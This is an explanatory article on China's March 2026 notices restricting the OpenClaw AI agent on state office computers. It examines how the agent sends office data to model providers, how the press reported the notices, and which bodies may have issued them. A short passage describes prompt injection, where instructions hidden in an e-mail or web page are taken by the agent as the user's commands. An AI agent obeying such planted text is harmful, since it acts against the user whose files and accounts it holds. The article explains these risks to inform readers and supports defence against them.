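# China's March 2026 notices against installing OpenClaw on state office computers

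## What is OpenClaw, and how did it reach Chinese offices?

In early March 2026, government agencies and state-owned companies in China, including some of the largest banks, received internal instructions not to install an AI program called OpenClaw on office computers. Bloomberg reported these notices on 11 March, and Reuters confirmed the restriction the same day from two sources of its own. No agency or company is known to have published the text of a notice, so most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. The published warnings about OpenClaw, which Chinese official bodies call advisories or risk alerts, are separate from these notices.

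OpenClaw is an AI agent, software that uses a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) to choose and carry out actions on a computer as well as answer questions. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it in November 2025. It is free and open-source, so anyone may read, change and run its code. Chinese users call the program "lobster", after its red lobster logo, and speak of "raising" one when they set it up and train it.

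### Harness and model

A chatbot stops once it has answered a question. If a user asks it to tidy a cluttered desktop, it will suggest some folders, whereas an agent will create the folders and move the files. China Briefing's *China Agentic AI OpenClaw Boom* (2026), an explainer for foreign businesses, describes the agent's process as a loop. The language model breaks the user's instruction into smaller tasks and writes out which tool to use first. A program on the user's machine runs that tool and passes the result back to the model, which then writes the next step. This repeats until the job is done.

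OpenClaw is a program that runs on the user's machine and contains no language model of its own. Gordon (2026), in *‘Raise a lobster’*, a report for Fortune, describes it with the industry term "agentic harness", meaning that it supplies instructions for splitting up a goal, connections to other software and a memory that lasts between conversations, while the user chooses an AI company's model to do the reasoning. Users can also add skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with code, for particular tasks.

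An OpenClaw installation usually runs partly on the employee's computer, where it has access to the files, and partly in a company's data centre.

### One office request, step by step

Suppose an employee opens Feishu, a workplace messenger from the Chinese company ByteDance, and types a request to collect last week's reports, write a weekly summary and e-mail it to the head of department.

The message passes through Feishu's servers, so the chat company has a copy of the request before it reaches the gateway, a program that runs continuously on the employee's computer. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, the gateway holds all the connections to chat apps, and each computer runs only one gateway. It needs login credentials for a Feishu account or bot to receive the message, and a rule about who may give it orders. By default, a stranger who writes to the agent gets a pairing code,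 and the gateway ignores the stranger's messages until the owner approves the code.

Next the gateway assembles the model's input. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* lists the parts: base instructions, a short list of the available skills, files that describe the user and the agent's role, and any special settings for this run. The gateway also adds earlier messages from the same conversation. All of this is stored on the employee's disk, and the gateway needs only permission to read its own folders.

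OpenClaw then sends the package over the internet to the model provider, using an account key. The model returns either a finished reply or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to do something on the computer. Here, the first tool call would be to list the files in a folder of reports.

The gateway carries out the tool call with whatever rights the employee's account has. According to OpenClaw's security guide, the agent can run arbitrary commands, read and write files, use network services and send messages to anyone. By default it runs commands without asking the owner first, which the developers defend as "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself" (UX means user experience). OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* adds that sandboxing, which would confine the agent to an isolated environment, is also off by default. The developers revise these pages as the software changes, so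 details may have differed in March 2026.

The agent can also open files outside its own folder. OpenClaw's *Where things live on disk* describes the agent's default workspace as a starting point and "not a hard sandbox". An agent assigned to summarise weekly reports can open a personnel file in another folder if the employee could open it.

The gateway now has the text of the first report, and the loop sends it to the model provider. The employee never chose to upload anything and may not notice, but the model can only summarise text it receives, so the reports themselves are sent outside the office. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* lists the stages of a run, in order, as intake, context assembly, model output, tool use, reply and storage. The middle stages repeat as often as the task requires, so summarising several reports may involve several transmissions.

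The gateway then saves the summary as a file and sends the e-mail under the employee's name. Sending it requires a password or token for the mail account, or a browser where the employee is already logged in. A confirmation appears in Feishu, and the gateway writes a transcript of the session to disk, where any person or program with access to the file can read it.

Promoters of the software have been careless about what stays local. *一人公司超级助手* ("Super-Assistant for the One-Person Company"), a handbook on the site of Tsinghua University's press, says that all data remain on the user's own machine and nothing goes to the cloud. It contradicts this by recommending that users connect cloud models such as Claude and DeepSeek. OpenClaw's own developers say that settings, memory and session records stay on the machine, while prompts go to the model provider and messages to the chat platform. Running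 a model locally keeps the prompts on the machine, but messages still pass through the chat platform's servers. An office that switches from an American cloud model to a Chinese one still sends its documents to an outside company, though a different one.

The developers also built OpenClaw for one person. Their guide assumes a single trusted operator for each gateway, and warns that anyone who can message a shared agent can direct it to do anything it has permission to do. They accept use within a company team whose members trust one another, on a dedicated machine with separate accounts. An ordinary office computer, with its owner's mail, documents and messenger all open, is nearly the opposite of that setup. It also exposes the agent to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an e-mail or web page so that the agent treats them as its user's commands.

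### From WhatsApp relay to OpenAI

The program had five names in just over two months. Willison (2026), a programmer who traced them through the history of the code, found that it began on 24 November 2025 as Warelay, a tool for relaying WhatsApp messages, and became CLAWDIS in December and Clawdbot in early January. It was renamed Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw on 30 January. Steinberger explained the last two changes in the post announcing the name OpenClaw. "Clawd" was a pun on Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, and Anthropic's lawyers asked him to reconsider the name. He replaced Moltbot because it "never quite rolled off the tongue".

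By then the project had over 100,000 stars on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, and by 2 March it had 247,000. Fudan University's *Interprets the Vision and Governance of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) put the number above 250,000 later that month, higher than the count for React, a widely used toolkit for building web pages. A star is a bookmark that takes almost no effort to add, so these numbers measure attention better than use.

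In mid-February Steinberger took a job at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the software would pass to a foundation and stay open-source, with OpenAI's continued support. In a statement quoted in MacStories' *OpenClaw Creator Peter Steinberger Joins OpenAI*, Steinberger said that OpenAI was already sponsoring the project. OpenAI hired the author and helped to pay for the work, but did not buy the program. On 10 March, however, *'AI lobster' propels launch of localized Chinese products* (Cheng, 2026) incorrectly told readers of the state newspaper China Daily that OpenAI had acquired the tool, which would have led anyone who believed it to take OpenClaw for an American company's product.

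### The boom in China

Chinese companies had commercial reasons to promote the program, because an agent calls its model many times for each task and companies that sell access to models charge by the amount of text processed. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, was among the first to release its own version, Kimi Claw, which needed no coding and came with free computing power. According to TechNode's *OpenClaw sparks boom as Chinese firms race into the AI agent era* (2026), Kimi Claw brought in so many paying users abroad that Moonshot's overseas revenue passed its domestic revenue for the first time. MiniMax followed with MaxClaw, which runs in the cloud, and Zhipu AI built a cloud version with Alibaba. Gordon found that within about a month, the cloud businesses of Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, JD.com and Baidu had all adopted OpenClaw or an offshoot.

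The important day for offices was probably Monday 9 March, when Tencent released WorkBuddy, an assistant that accepts OpenClaw's skills and works through WeCom, Tencent's messenger for businesses. WorkBuddy sorts and answers e-mail, arranges meetings and summarises documents, and according to Cheng it takes one minute to set up. Tencent was also testing QClaw, which installed OpenClaw itself on a Windows or Mac computer with one click and let the owner control it from WeChat or QQ, China's two big chat apps. *QClaw*, a running file on the product by the Chinese technology site DoNews, reports that it had more than a million users after a week of testing. The same Monday, the state-backed national supercomputing network connected its own OpenClaw service to the workplace apps Feishu and WeCom, while other parts of the state were telling their offices not to install OpenClaw.

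The Asset, a finance magazine, reported that some financial firms in China were also testing OpenClaw for picking securities and analysing financial statements.

On Friday 6 March, nearly 1,000 people took their laptops to Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen, where engineers installed OpenClaw for free. Gordon mentions students, retirees and office workers in the line. Paid installers charged 50 to 300 yuan ($7 to $40) for remote installation and about 500 yuan for a home visit, and they also removed the program for customers who became nervous about it. One Beijing programmer's side business grew to over 100 employees and 7,000 orders within weeks, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Platform Economy Is an AI Deployment Engine*. Several local governments offered grants to businesses that built on OpenClaw.

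On 11 March, the day of the Bloomberg report, people were queuing at Baidu's headquarters in Beijing for the same service. Baidu (2026) launched DuClaw that day, a version of OpenClaw that runs in a web browser and needs no installation, and planned to link it to WeCom, Feishu and Alibaba's DingTalk. Reuters' *OpenClaw Craze Turns Ordinary Chinese into 'Lobster' Farmers* (2026) includes a photograph of another line at Baidu's offices on 17 March, after the notices had been reported.

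It is hard to tell how much of this reached state offices. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a mid-March count by the security firm SecurityScorecard of 85,000 active copies in China and 48,900 in the United States. The China figure is far below the million users credited to QClaw alone, so the two must measure different things. SecurityScorecard most likely detects only copies that are visible from the internet. Neither number distinguishes office computers from home computers. By 11 March, however, an employee with no technical skill could have the agent running on a work machine within minutes, through a messenger the office already used.

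The enthusiasm did not last the year. By September, the United States had more copies running than China, according to *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (Capelouto, 2026). TechNode's *Tencent’s QClaw to stop operating on December 24* (2026) attributes QClaw's planned closure to "business adjustments".

### The official bodies

The notices went to government agencies and state-owned enterprises, which are companies that the central or a local government owns or controls. China's largest banks, for example, count as state-owned because the state holds controlling stakes in them, even though they trade on stock exchanges and have private shareholders.

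The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates manufacturing, telecommunications and the software industry. It also runs the NVDB, a platform for sharing information on cyber threats and software vulnerabilities. CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, monitors attacks and coordinates the response to them. It reports to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, rather than to MIIT.

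The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) holds the government's shares in state-owned enterprises. Its central office oversees the big industrial groups, such as the oil companies and power grids, but not the big state banks, where the finance ministry and a state investment company hold the shares. The central bank, the People's Bank of China, sets monetary policy and supervises payment systems. It also backs the National Internet Finance Association of China (NIFA), which Caixin's *China Internet Finance Body Raises Alarm Over OpenClaw AI* (2026) describes as a self-regulatory body, meaning an industry association rather than a government department.

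## What did the notices say, and whom did they cover?

Bloomberg and Reuters both reported on 11 March that state bodies were warning against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Their sources differed on how strict the instructions were, and only Bloomberg's sources described written notices.

### What Bloomberg's sources said

Bloomberg published the story first. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) appears to be the second update, stamped 6:38 UTC, mid-afternoon in Beijing. The Indian news site ThePrint reprinted the story at length as *China restricts govt use of OpenClaw AI apps over security concerns* (2026).

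According to people familiar with the matter, government agencies and state-owned enterprises, "including the largest banks", received notices in March 2026 that warned them, for security reasons, against installing OpenClaw on office devices.

Some of Bloomberg's sources said that several of these organisations had to tell their superiors if they had already installed related apps, for security checks and possible removal of the apps. Some said that the restrictions amounted to a ban for certain employees, including staff at state-run banks and some government agencies, who could not install OpenClaw on office computers or on personal phones that used the company's network. One said that the ban also extended to the families of military personnel. The sources said that other notices required only approval before use.

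Bloomberg did not say how many people it had spoken to, where they worked, or whether they had read a notice themselves or heard about it from a colleague. There were probably at least three, since "some of the people" should mean more than one but not all.

The reprints differ on what these people were discussing. In ThePrint's text, and in The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*, they asked for anonymity to discuss "a private announcement". The Taipei Times, which ran an edited version on 12 March, has "private memos". An announcement would suggest a single text sent to everybody, while memos would suggest that various offices wrote their own. The range of instructions fits memos better, but an editor may have changed the phrase for style, so the wording is weak evidence.

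### What Reuters could confirm

Reuters first summarised Bloomberg's main claim in *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (Parashuraman, 2026), adding that it "could not immediately verify the report". A longer Reuters report with the same date cites two sources, who withheld their names because they were not authorised to speak to the media.

One source said that regulators had told staff at state-owned enterprises not to deploy OpenClaw, in some cases even on personal devices. The other, from a government agency, said the agency had not banned the software outright but had warned staff about the safety risks and advised them not to install it.

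The Reuters report is good confirmation of Bloomberg's central claim that state bodies were steering their staff away from OpenClaw, but it doesn't confirm most of the details. Reuters has nothing from its own two sources about banks, reporting existing installations, prior approval or military families. Those details rest on Bloomberg's sources alone. The gaps are no reason to think Bloomberg was wrong, since two people can only describe what they have come across. Because the sources are anonymous, a reader also can't rule out that someone spoke to both agencies.

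The agency employee's account is consistent with Bloomberg's, since Bloomberg had already reported that the instructions varied. An agency could have merely advised its staff against installing OpenClaw while a bank forbade it. The difference may also have been smaller in practice than it sounds, because an employee whose superiors advise against installing a program has little reason to test whether they meant it as an order.

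The two agencies also described different steps in the process. Bloomberg reported that organisations had received notices, whereas Reuters reported that organisations had warned their staff. Both could be true of the same instruction if a regulator wrote to a company and the company then wrote to its employees, and the instruction could have become stricter as it was passed on. GMT Eight's *“Lobster” Contained* (2026), an article on a financial news site, supports this reading for the banks, reporting that several received notices from their supervisors and some then imposed their own bans.

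GMT Eight's *Banks have received risk alerts from regulatory agencies about "lobster" risks* (2026), a newsflash of 12 March on the same site, describes a much weaker instruction. It reports that regulators warned some banks of several security flaws in the initial version of OpenClaw that attackers could use to get into a system, run code on it remotely and take sensitive data. The regulators told departments to review their use of related products, install updates promptly and fix the flaws. Because it calls for updates, the alert seems to allow continued use. The newsflash gives no source and does not name the regulators, so it deserves much less weight than either agency's report.

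### The instructions, from strictest to mildest

The table ranks the reported instructions by strength. The duty to report existing installations comes last because it could accompany any of the others.

| Instruction | Who had to follow it | Devices | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on installing | Certain employees, including some at state-run banks and government agencies | Office computers, and personal phones on the company's network | Bloomberg: "some of the people" |
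| Extension of that ban to relatives | Families of military personnel | Not stated | Bloomberg: one person |
| Order not to deploy | Staff at state-owned enterprises | Personal devices in some cases; otherwise not stated | Reuters: one person |
| Approval required before use | Not stated | Not stated | Bloomberg: "the people" |
| Warning against installing | Government agencies and state-owned enterprises; Bloomberg adds the largest banks | Office devices | Bloomberg: an unstated number of people; Reuters: two people |
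| Advice against installing, with no outright ban | Staff at one government agency | Not stated | Reuters: one person |
| Alert to update and close security holes | Some banks | Not stated | GMT Eight: no source given |
| Duty to report existing installations for checks and possible removal | Several agencies and state-owned enterprises | Not stated | Bloomberg: "some of the people" |

The requirement for prior approval is the hardest to classify because its effect depended on how IT departments handled requests. A department that approved most requests did little more than stop employees from installing the program on impulse, while one that refused every request effectively banned it. Neither agency reported how often employees asked for approval or whether they got it.

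Three of these entries rest on a single person each. The agency employee's account is the least troubling because it concerns that person's own workplace. The Reuters source on state-owned enterprises made a broader claim about what regulators had told staff at more than one company. Bloomberg's sources support the general point, but they limited the rule on personal equipment to phones using the company's network. Reuters' phrase "personal devices" has no such limit and could include a laptop that never leaves the employee's home. The Reuters source may have meant to include such laptops, or may have been loosely describing the rule Bloomberg reported.

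The claim about military families has the weakest support. It would extend the restriction beyond the workplace to people whose only connection with the state may be a relative in the military. Bloomberg attributed it to one person and did not say who gave the order, which relatives it covered or which devices it applied to. Neither agency reported any instruction to soldiers themselves, although it would be strange to restrict their relatives and not them. Other reports, including The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026), repeat the claim but add no second source.

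### Which software, and which devices

OpenClaw came in many forms by March, and the reports don't make clear which ones the notices covered. Bloomberg wrote that organisations had to disclose "related apps". That could include Tencent's QClaw, which installed OpenClaw, and perhaps WorkBuddy, which only accepted OpenClaw's skills. Reuters' sources mentioned only OpenClaw. If the notices named only the original program, an office could have complied by switching to a Chinese company's version that had much the same access to the office's files.

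Most of the reported instructions concern installing the software. Read literally, a rule against installing would not have stopped an employee from opening Baidu's browser-based DuClaw on an office computer and giving it a document to work on, though a rule requiring approval before use would have. The Reuters source on state-owned enterprises used the word "deploy", which could cover either installation or use. The notices may well make this clear, but that can't be confirmed without their text.

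The ban on installing OpenClaw on personal phones is also hard to interpret, because OpenClaw's gateway, which reads files and runs commands, normally sits on a computer, and the owner uses a phone mainly to send requests through a chat app. The ban might therefore refer to companion apps or to Chinese products built on OpenClaw. It would not stop an employee from using WeChat at work to direct an agent on a computer at home. The mention of the company's network suggests a concern about what a compromised phone could reach from inside the office, which would also explain why the rule, as Bloomberg described it, did not cover a phone on its own mobile connection.

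### Which organisations

The term "state-owned enterprise" covers both national oil companies and a small city's bus company. Among these enterprises, Bloomberg singled out only the largest banks, and it named none of them. The reports are even less specific about government agencies, since neither says whether the notices went to central ministries, local offices or both.

Some local offices were still using the software. Reuters reported that Futian, a district of Shenzhen, had used OpenClaw to build an agent for civil servants' work, and said it was unclear whether the restrictions would end all such government use. On 13 March, two days after the reports, China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026) praised the district's new system, DinTal Claw. The district government had launched this localised version of OpenClaw the weekend before, as the latest stage of a "digital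 employee" project begun in 2025 with the Chinese model DeepSeek. A state newspaper would hardly have promoted the system if the central government had just forbidden all public offices to use such software. Futian may have had approval, its adapted version may not have counted as OpenClaw under the notices, or no notice may have reached the district.

Neither agency mentioned universities, most of which are public in China, but some universities issued their own instructions. NTD's *China’s OpenClaw AI Boom Turns Into a Security Crackdown* (2026) reported that several, including the Nanjing Institute of Technology, had ordered students and staff to uninstall OpenClaw from campus systems and had warned against using it for work with teaching, research or administrative data. NTD, a broadcaster with ties to the Falun Gong movement, is hostile to the Chinese government, but here it was citing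 the universities' own notices.

The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state university in Beijing, was more permissive. Its checklist, *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查* ("Checking for Network Security Risks in OpenClaw and Other Open-Source AI Agents"), is for people already running the program. It tells them to check whether the gateway is open to the campus network and, if so, to restrict it to their own machine. They should turn on authentication with a random token of at least 32 characters, run OpenClaw from an account with few privileges and replace any keys stored in its settings. They must keep university passwords, bank details and secret research data out of OpenClaw.

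A university checklist shows that state institutions could reach opposite conclusions about the same software in the same month, with one ordering its removal and another explaining how to run it more safely. This makes the mix of bans, approvals and advice in the two news reports less surprising. The checklist is not one of the notices that Bloomberg described, however, so it is not evidence of their wording.

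### The word "ban"

Bloomberg's headline said China was moving to "curb" the use of OpenClaw, which is accurate. Many other outlets chose a stronger word. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* says in its first sentence only that the central government "warned" agencies and enterprises. The Online Citizen wrote "barred" in its summary but explained further down that some notices merely required approval. ThePrint kept Bloomberg's text but added its own line above it, where most readers would see it first, stating that employees "are banned from installing OpenClaw on office computers & personal phones". That line left out that Bloomberg had written "certain employees", had limited the phones to those on the company's network, and had attributed the whole claim to some of its sources.

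Within a week, an official publication abroad had repeated the claim of a ban. ThaiCERT's *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026), a bulletin from Thailand's government cybersecurity agency dated 16 March, said China had reportedly banned the software. Reuters also called it unclear "how widespread the ban is", even though it had earlier quoted an agency employee who said there was no outright ban.

*AI bot hype in China*, an article on the German technology site heise online, attributes the advice to keep OpenClaw off work devices to CNCERT, citing both a CNCERT post on WeChat and the Bloomberg report. However, CNCERT's warning was a published advisory, and Bloomberg did not mention CNCERT in connection with the notices. The article also presents the duty to report existing installations as a rule for anyone using the software at work, though Bloomberg's sources attributed it to several organisations.

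If Bloomberg's sources were right, some employees at some banks and agencies faced a ban. One agency only gave advice, and some offices let staff ask for approval. China did not ban installation nationwide. On 22 March, CNCERT and an industry association published security guidance recommending that ordinary users install OpenClaw on dedicated devices or virtual machines (simulated computers isolated from the real one), according to Newsgd's *China releases OpenClaw security guidance for users, cloud providers, developers* (2026). That advice would make no sense if installation were illegal. Even in finance, the published language was milder than the headlines. Du (2026) reported in *China Internet Finance Body Urges Caution on OpenClaw Use in Financial Sector* that the National Internet Finance Association urged institutions to be careful when applying the software.

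### Missing facts, and later evidence

Neither Bloomberg nor Reuters identified any organisation that had received a notice or reported how many notices there were. Both placed the events "in recent days", which puts them in early March. Tom's Hardware narrowed this to "this week", apparently with no further evidence. Neither agency reported how long the restrictions would last, whether anyone would review them, or what would happen to an employee who ignored them.

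No Chinese authority is known to have confirmed or denied the notices, in Chinese or in English. Bloomberg sent written questions to the industry ministry and to SASAC, and neither replied immediately. Reuters also received no immediate reply. Investors took the report seriously. Tencent's shares lost much of that day's gain after the news, and MiniMax's lost all of theirs and fell more than 1% below the previous close. But investors were relying on the same anonymous accounts as everyone else, so their reaction is not independent evidence of what the notices contained.

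The closest thing to later evidence is a China Daily article from 16 April, *Lenders unveil own OpenClaw AI versions* (Jiang, 2026), which reported that two large state-owned commercial banks had announced their own versions of the software. One was the Postal Savings Bank of China, which worked with openJiuwen, an open-source framework for building agents. Analysts told the paper that banks could not deploy open-source agents directly and had to run them privately with stronger safeguards. This is consistent with the restrictions on the original program still being in force in April, but the analysts attributed it to the banks' heavy regulation and aversion to risk, which would have made them cautious with or without a notice.

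## Who issued the notices?

No public evidence identifies the office that wrote the notices. Bloomberg attributed the restrictions to "Chinese authorities" and one Reuters source to "regulators", but neither named a particular body. Most likely, several regulators wrote to the organisations they supervise, which then instructed their own staff. This inference is based more on how the Chinese state works than on what sources told reporters.

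### The original attributions

The Bloomberg Law version says in its opening line that "Chinese authorities" moved to restrict the software, but those are the reporters' words. The people they interviewed described only the recipients, and nobody in The Star's reprint of the full story says who sent the notices. "Authorities" could mean the cabinet, a ministry, a city government or a bank supervisor.

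The only person in either report who described a sender was the Reuters source who spoke of regulators. The plural may mean that several bodies were involved, or that the source didn't know which one was. People also use the word loosely. *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* (Liao and Chen, 2026), for example, is about CNCERT, which does not supervise companies. The warning at the other Reuters source's agency could have been the agency's own idea or an order from above.

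Both news agencies sent questions to SASAC and MIIT and got no answer. This is weak evidence that either body issued the notices, because reporters ask whoever seems likely to know. Neither report mentions a question to the internet regulator, the secrecy administration or the banking supervisor, which are all at least as plausible.

### How later reports named a source

Tom's Hardware presented an inference as Bloomberg's finding when it wrote that "China's central government" had warned enterprises and agencies. The wording probably came from Bloomberg's phrase "Beijing's growing concern", since journalists often use "Beijing" to mean the central government, but that phrase is the reporters' commentary and not information from their sources. Reuters wrote of "central government regulators", but in a sentence about published warnings. A central origin is plausible, particularly for the notices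 to the largest banks, whose main supervisors are central bodies.

heise online's claim that CNCERT was behind the restriction has less support. Huanqiu published the text of CNCERT's 10 March alert in *国家互联网应急中心发布关于OpenClaw安全应用的风险提示* ("National Internet Emergency Centre Issues Risk Alert on the Safe Use of OpenClaw"). The alert recommends security measures for organisations and individuals to take "when deploying and using" the program, so it is advice for people who are going to install it. It names finance and energy as industries where a breach could paralyse whole business systems, which may have contributed to the confusion. heise online also wrote that Bloomberg's sources had seen the instructions, but Bloomberg had described the sources only as "familiar with the matter".

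The law firm Freshfields, by contrast, names no central body in *Agentic AI security risks*. It says that the agencies and enterprises themselves warned their staff, after repeated warnings from regulators. This account closely follows the first sentence of the Reuters report. It is the safest of the later versions, though it omits the Reuters source who said that regulators had given the instruction.

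### Legal powers over software in state offices

China has no single office in charge of every state employee's computer. The main statute is the Cybersecurity Law. According to Library of Congress' *China* (2026), an amended version took effect on 1 January 2026, about ten weeks before the notices. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the current text as *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026). Article 9 makes the internet regulator responsible for overall coordination and leaves supervision to the telecommunications department (MIIT), the police and "other relevant agencies", each within its own field.

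The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, divides responsibility in a similar way. Article 6 makes each region and department responsible for the data it collects and produces, and assigns supervision to the regulators of each sector, including finance.

Neither law contains a general power to ban a named program from office computers. Article 67 of the Cybersecurity Law comes closest. It allows regulators to make operators of critical infrastructure stop using products that have not passed a required national security review. But the review applies to products an operator procures, and the fine is one to ten times the purchase price. OpenClaw is free, so the fine would be zero. Whoever issued the notices probably relied on a more ordinary basis, such as the general duty to keep networks safe or a superior's authority over subordinates.

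#### SASAC and the industry ministry

SASAC's influence comes from ownership. It has a say in choosing senior managers at state-owned companies and assesses their performance, so an oil company is unlikely to ignore its advice on software, even though Article 9 does not mention SASAC by name. A SASAC notice would fit the Reuters source's account of staff at state-owned enterprises. It would not explain the rest of what Bloomberg reported, because SASAC has no authority over ministries and does not hold the state's shares in the big banks. There is no direct evidence that SASAC sent anything.

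MIIT has a formal role under Article 9, and its NVDB platform published advice on OpenClaw on 11 March, so the ministry was working on the subject. It could instruct the telecoms carriers, which it regulates, but it cannot normally give binding orders to other ministries, because they are of equal rank in the Chinese system. An MIIT warning to another ministry would carry technical authority, but that ministry would decide what to tell its staff. Apart from the reporters' unanswered questions, nobody has linked the notices to MIIT.

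#### The internet regulator

The Cyberspace Administration of China is a more likely source of the notices. It coordinates cybersecurity across the government and is also the office of a Communist Party commission, so it can reach party bodies as well as state ones. Trivium China's *Beijing throws cold water on the OpenClaw frenzy* (2026) notes that the agency's subordinate CNCERT was also warning about OpenClaw the day before Bloomberg's report.

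The reported duty to tell superiors about existing installations also resembles a provision of the law. Under Article 56, when the risk of an incident rises, government departments at provincial level or above must require organisations and their staff to "promptly collect and report relevant information". Article 58 allows these departments to summon the head of an organisation whose network poses a serious risk and to demand corrections. The internet regulator could therefore have given such an instruction, but this doesn't show that it did, because other departments have the same powers.

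#### The secrecy administration

The National Administration of State Secrets Protection rarely appears in coverage of OpenClaw, but its powers fit the notices best. In Lexis China's translation, *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), Articles 5 and 6 oblige every state body, enterprise and citizen to guard state secrets, and put the administration in charge of this nationwide, with local offices down to county level. In practice its reach is narrower. Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* explains that the 2024 revision mainly affects government agencies and enterprises with access to secrets. That would include many ministries and defence manufacturers but probably not a city bus company.

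Under Articles 51 and 52 of the *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024, Chinese text from NPC Observer), the administration can inspect organisations, run technical tests where necessary, set deadlines for fixing weaknesses and order organisations to stop using equipment that could leak secrets. Bloomberg's sources described "security checks and possible removal", which is close to this procedure.

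One could object that the notices concerned ordinary office computers, where there should be no state secrets. Article 31 forbids storing or processing secrets on unclassified systems, and forbids connecting classified systems to the internet without approved protection. An employee who ran OpenClaw with a cloud model on a classified computer would very likely have broken the law even without a notice.

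Agencies also have to protect "work secrets", which weakens this objection. These are matters that aren't state secrets but would do some harm if leaked, such as a draft policy or an internal personnel discussion. Article 64 of the State Secrets Law covers them, and Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that the concept applies mainly to government staff. Ordinary office computers hold plenty of such material. The secrecy administration therefore had a reason and the power to act, but no source has connected it with the notices.

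#### Financial regulators

There is slightly more evidence about the banks. Article 33 of the Cybersecurity Law lists finance among the sectors with critical infrastructure, and Articles 34 and 54 require the departments responsible for each sector to supervise its security and run a warning system for it. A supervisor such as the National Financial Regulatory Administration, which oversees banks and insurers, can therefore send banks a warning without publishing it. GMT Eight reported that several banks received such notices, but it named neither the supervisors nor a source, so its report still needs confirmation.

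Tom's Hardware mentions a separate warning from the People's Bank of China, but it quotes a general remark from the bank's annual technology conference that the financial sector should manage AI in a "proactive yet prudent, safe and orderly" way. A bank could follow that advice either by using OpenClaw carefully or by prohibiting it.

The National Internet Finance Association warned about OpenClaw by name. Caixin reported on 20 March that the association had issued its alert the week before, to consumers as well as financial institutions. Such alerts are normal, since Article 31 of the Cybersecurity Law requires industry associations to send their members regular risk alerts. But the association is unlikely to have issued the confidential ban, because its alert was public and it can't order a state bank to remove software.

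#### The armed forces and state security

Article 79 leaves the security of military networks to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. If Bloomberg's single source was right about the instruction to families of military personnel, it almost certainly came through the military rather than a civilian regulator. The notices would then have had at least two issuers.

The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, published a safety manual for OpenClaw users on 17 March, according to MLex's *China warns users of risks from 'OpenClaw' AI agent, urges tighter controls* (2026). The manual adds little to the case that the ministry issued the notices, because it came out a week after they became known and a manual for users is an odd follow-up to a ban.

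#### A single order from the top

Only a body above all these regulators, such as the cabinet or a Communist Party commission, could have sent a single document to everybody. The party could have passed it down through its committees inside ministries, state firms and banks. Article 3 of both the Cybersecurity Law and the State Secrets Law puts cybersecurity and secrecy work under party leadership.

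A single detailed order is unlikely, because it would probably have produced roughly the same rule everywhere instead of a mix of bans, approvals and advice. The Shenzhen government's website also carried China Daily's praise for the Futian system. A short, vague instruction from the top to "manage the risk" would fit all of this, because it would leave the details to each recipient, but nothing currently public can confirm or exclude it.

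### Employers as authors

An organisation can ban a program from its own computers without a regulator's permission. Article 23 of the Cybersecurity Law requires every network operator to have internal security rules and put someone in charge of them, and Article 8 of the State Secrets Law has a similar requirement for secrecy. Article 40 of the Data Security Law requires a state agency to follow a strict approval procedure before it entrusts outsiders with storing or processing government data. Sending office documents to a model provider arguably falls under that rule, and if so, an agency's security department had good grounds to stop unapproved use without waiting for instructions.

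It also had an incentive to be strict. Under Article 72 of the Cybersecurity Law, if the operator of a government network neglects its security duties, the higher-level agency orders corrections and the people responsible face disciplinary action. The law sets no corresponding penalty for banning a program that turns out to be harmless. A cautious head of IT may well turn a mild warning about OpenClaw into a ban.

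A notice from a private university shows how a warning can become stricter in this way as it is passed on. Shanghai Jian Qiao University's *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示* ("Tips on the Safe Use of OpenClaw Agent Software") repeats much of CNCERT's alert almost word for word, but it describes OpenClaw's system permissions as "extremely high" where CNCERT wrote "fairly high". It lists eight risks instead of CNCERT's four, including dishonest paid installers and unexpectedly large bills for using a model. CNCERT addressed its measures to people deploying the program, while the university also advises people not to install it on their main work device.

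This university is not a state agency, and Bloomberg did not describe its notice, so the example shows only that the mechanism exists. The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences (UCAS) went no further than its checklist for existing users, so organisations did not always move towards prohibition.

Employers probably wrote many of the instructions that staff read. But Bloomberg's sources and one of Reuters' sources described instructions that came from outside the organisation, so unless both accounts are wrong, employers did not issue all of them.

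### Comparison with the NVDB's advice

The published document closest to the notices is the NVDB's list of "six dos and six don'ts" of 11 March. The NVDB wrote it with agent providers, cybersecurity companies and operators of vulnerability-reporting platforms. Some of these contributors probably had products to sell, which may be one reason the list explains how to use OpenClaw rather than telling readers to avoid it.

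The first of the four scenarios in the NVDB's guidance is an office that connects OpenClaw to its management systems to process documents, analyse data and help with administration. The NVDB recommends putting the agent on a separate part of the network, testing it before deployment, limiting its permissions to the minimum and keeping complete logs. It also tells organisations to forbid "unapproved" OpenClaw terminals on internal networks. Employees would then have to ask before using the program, which is very close to the prior approval that some of the notices required.

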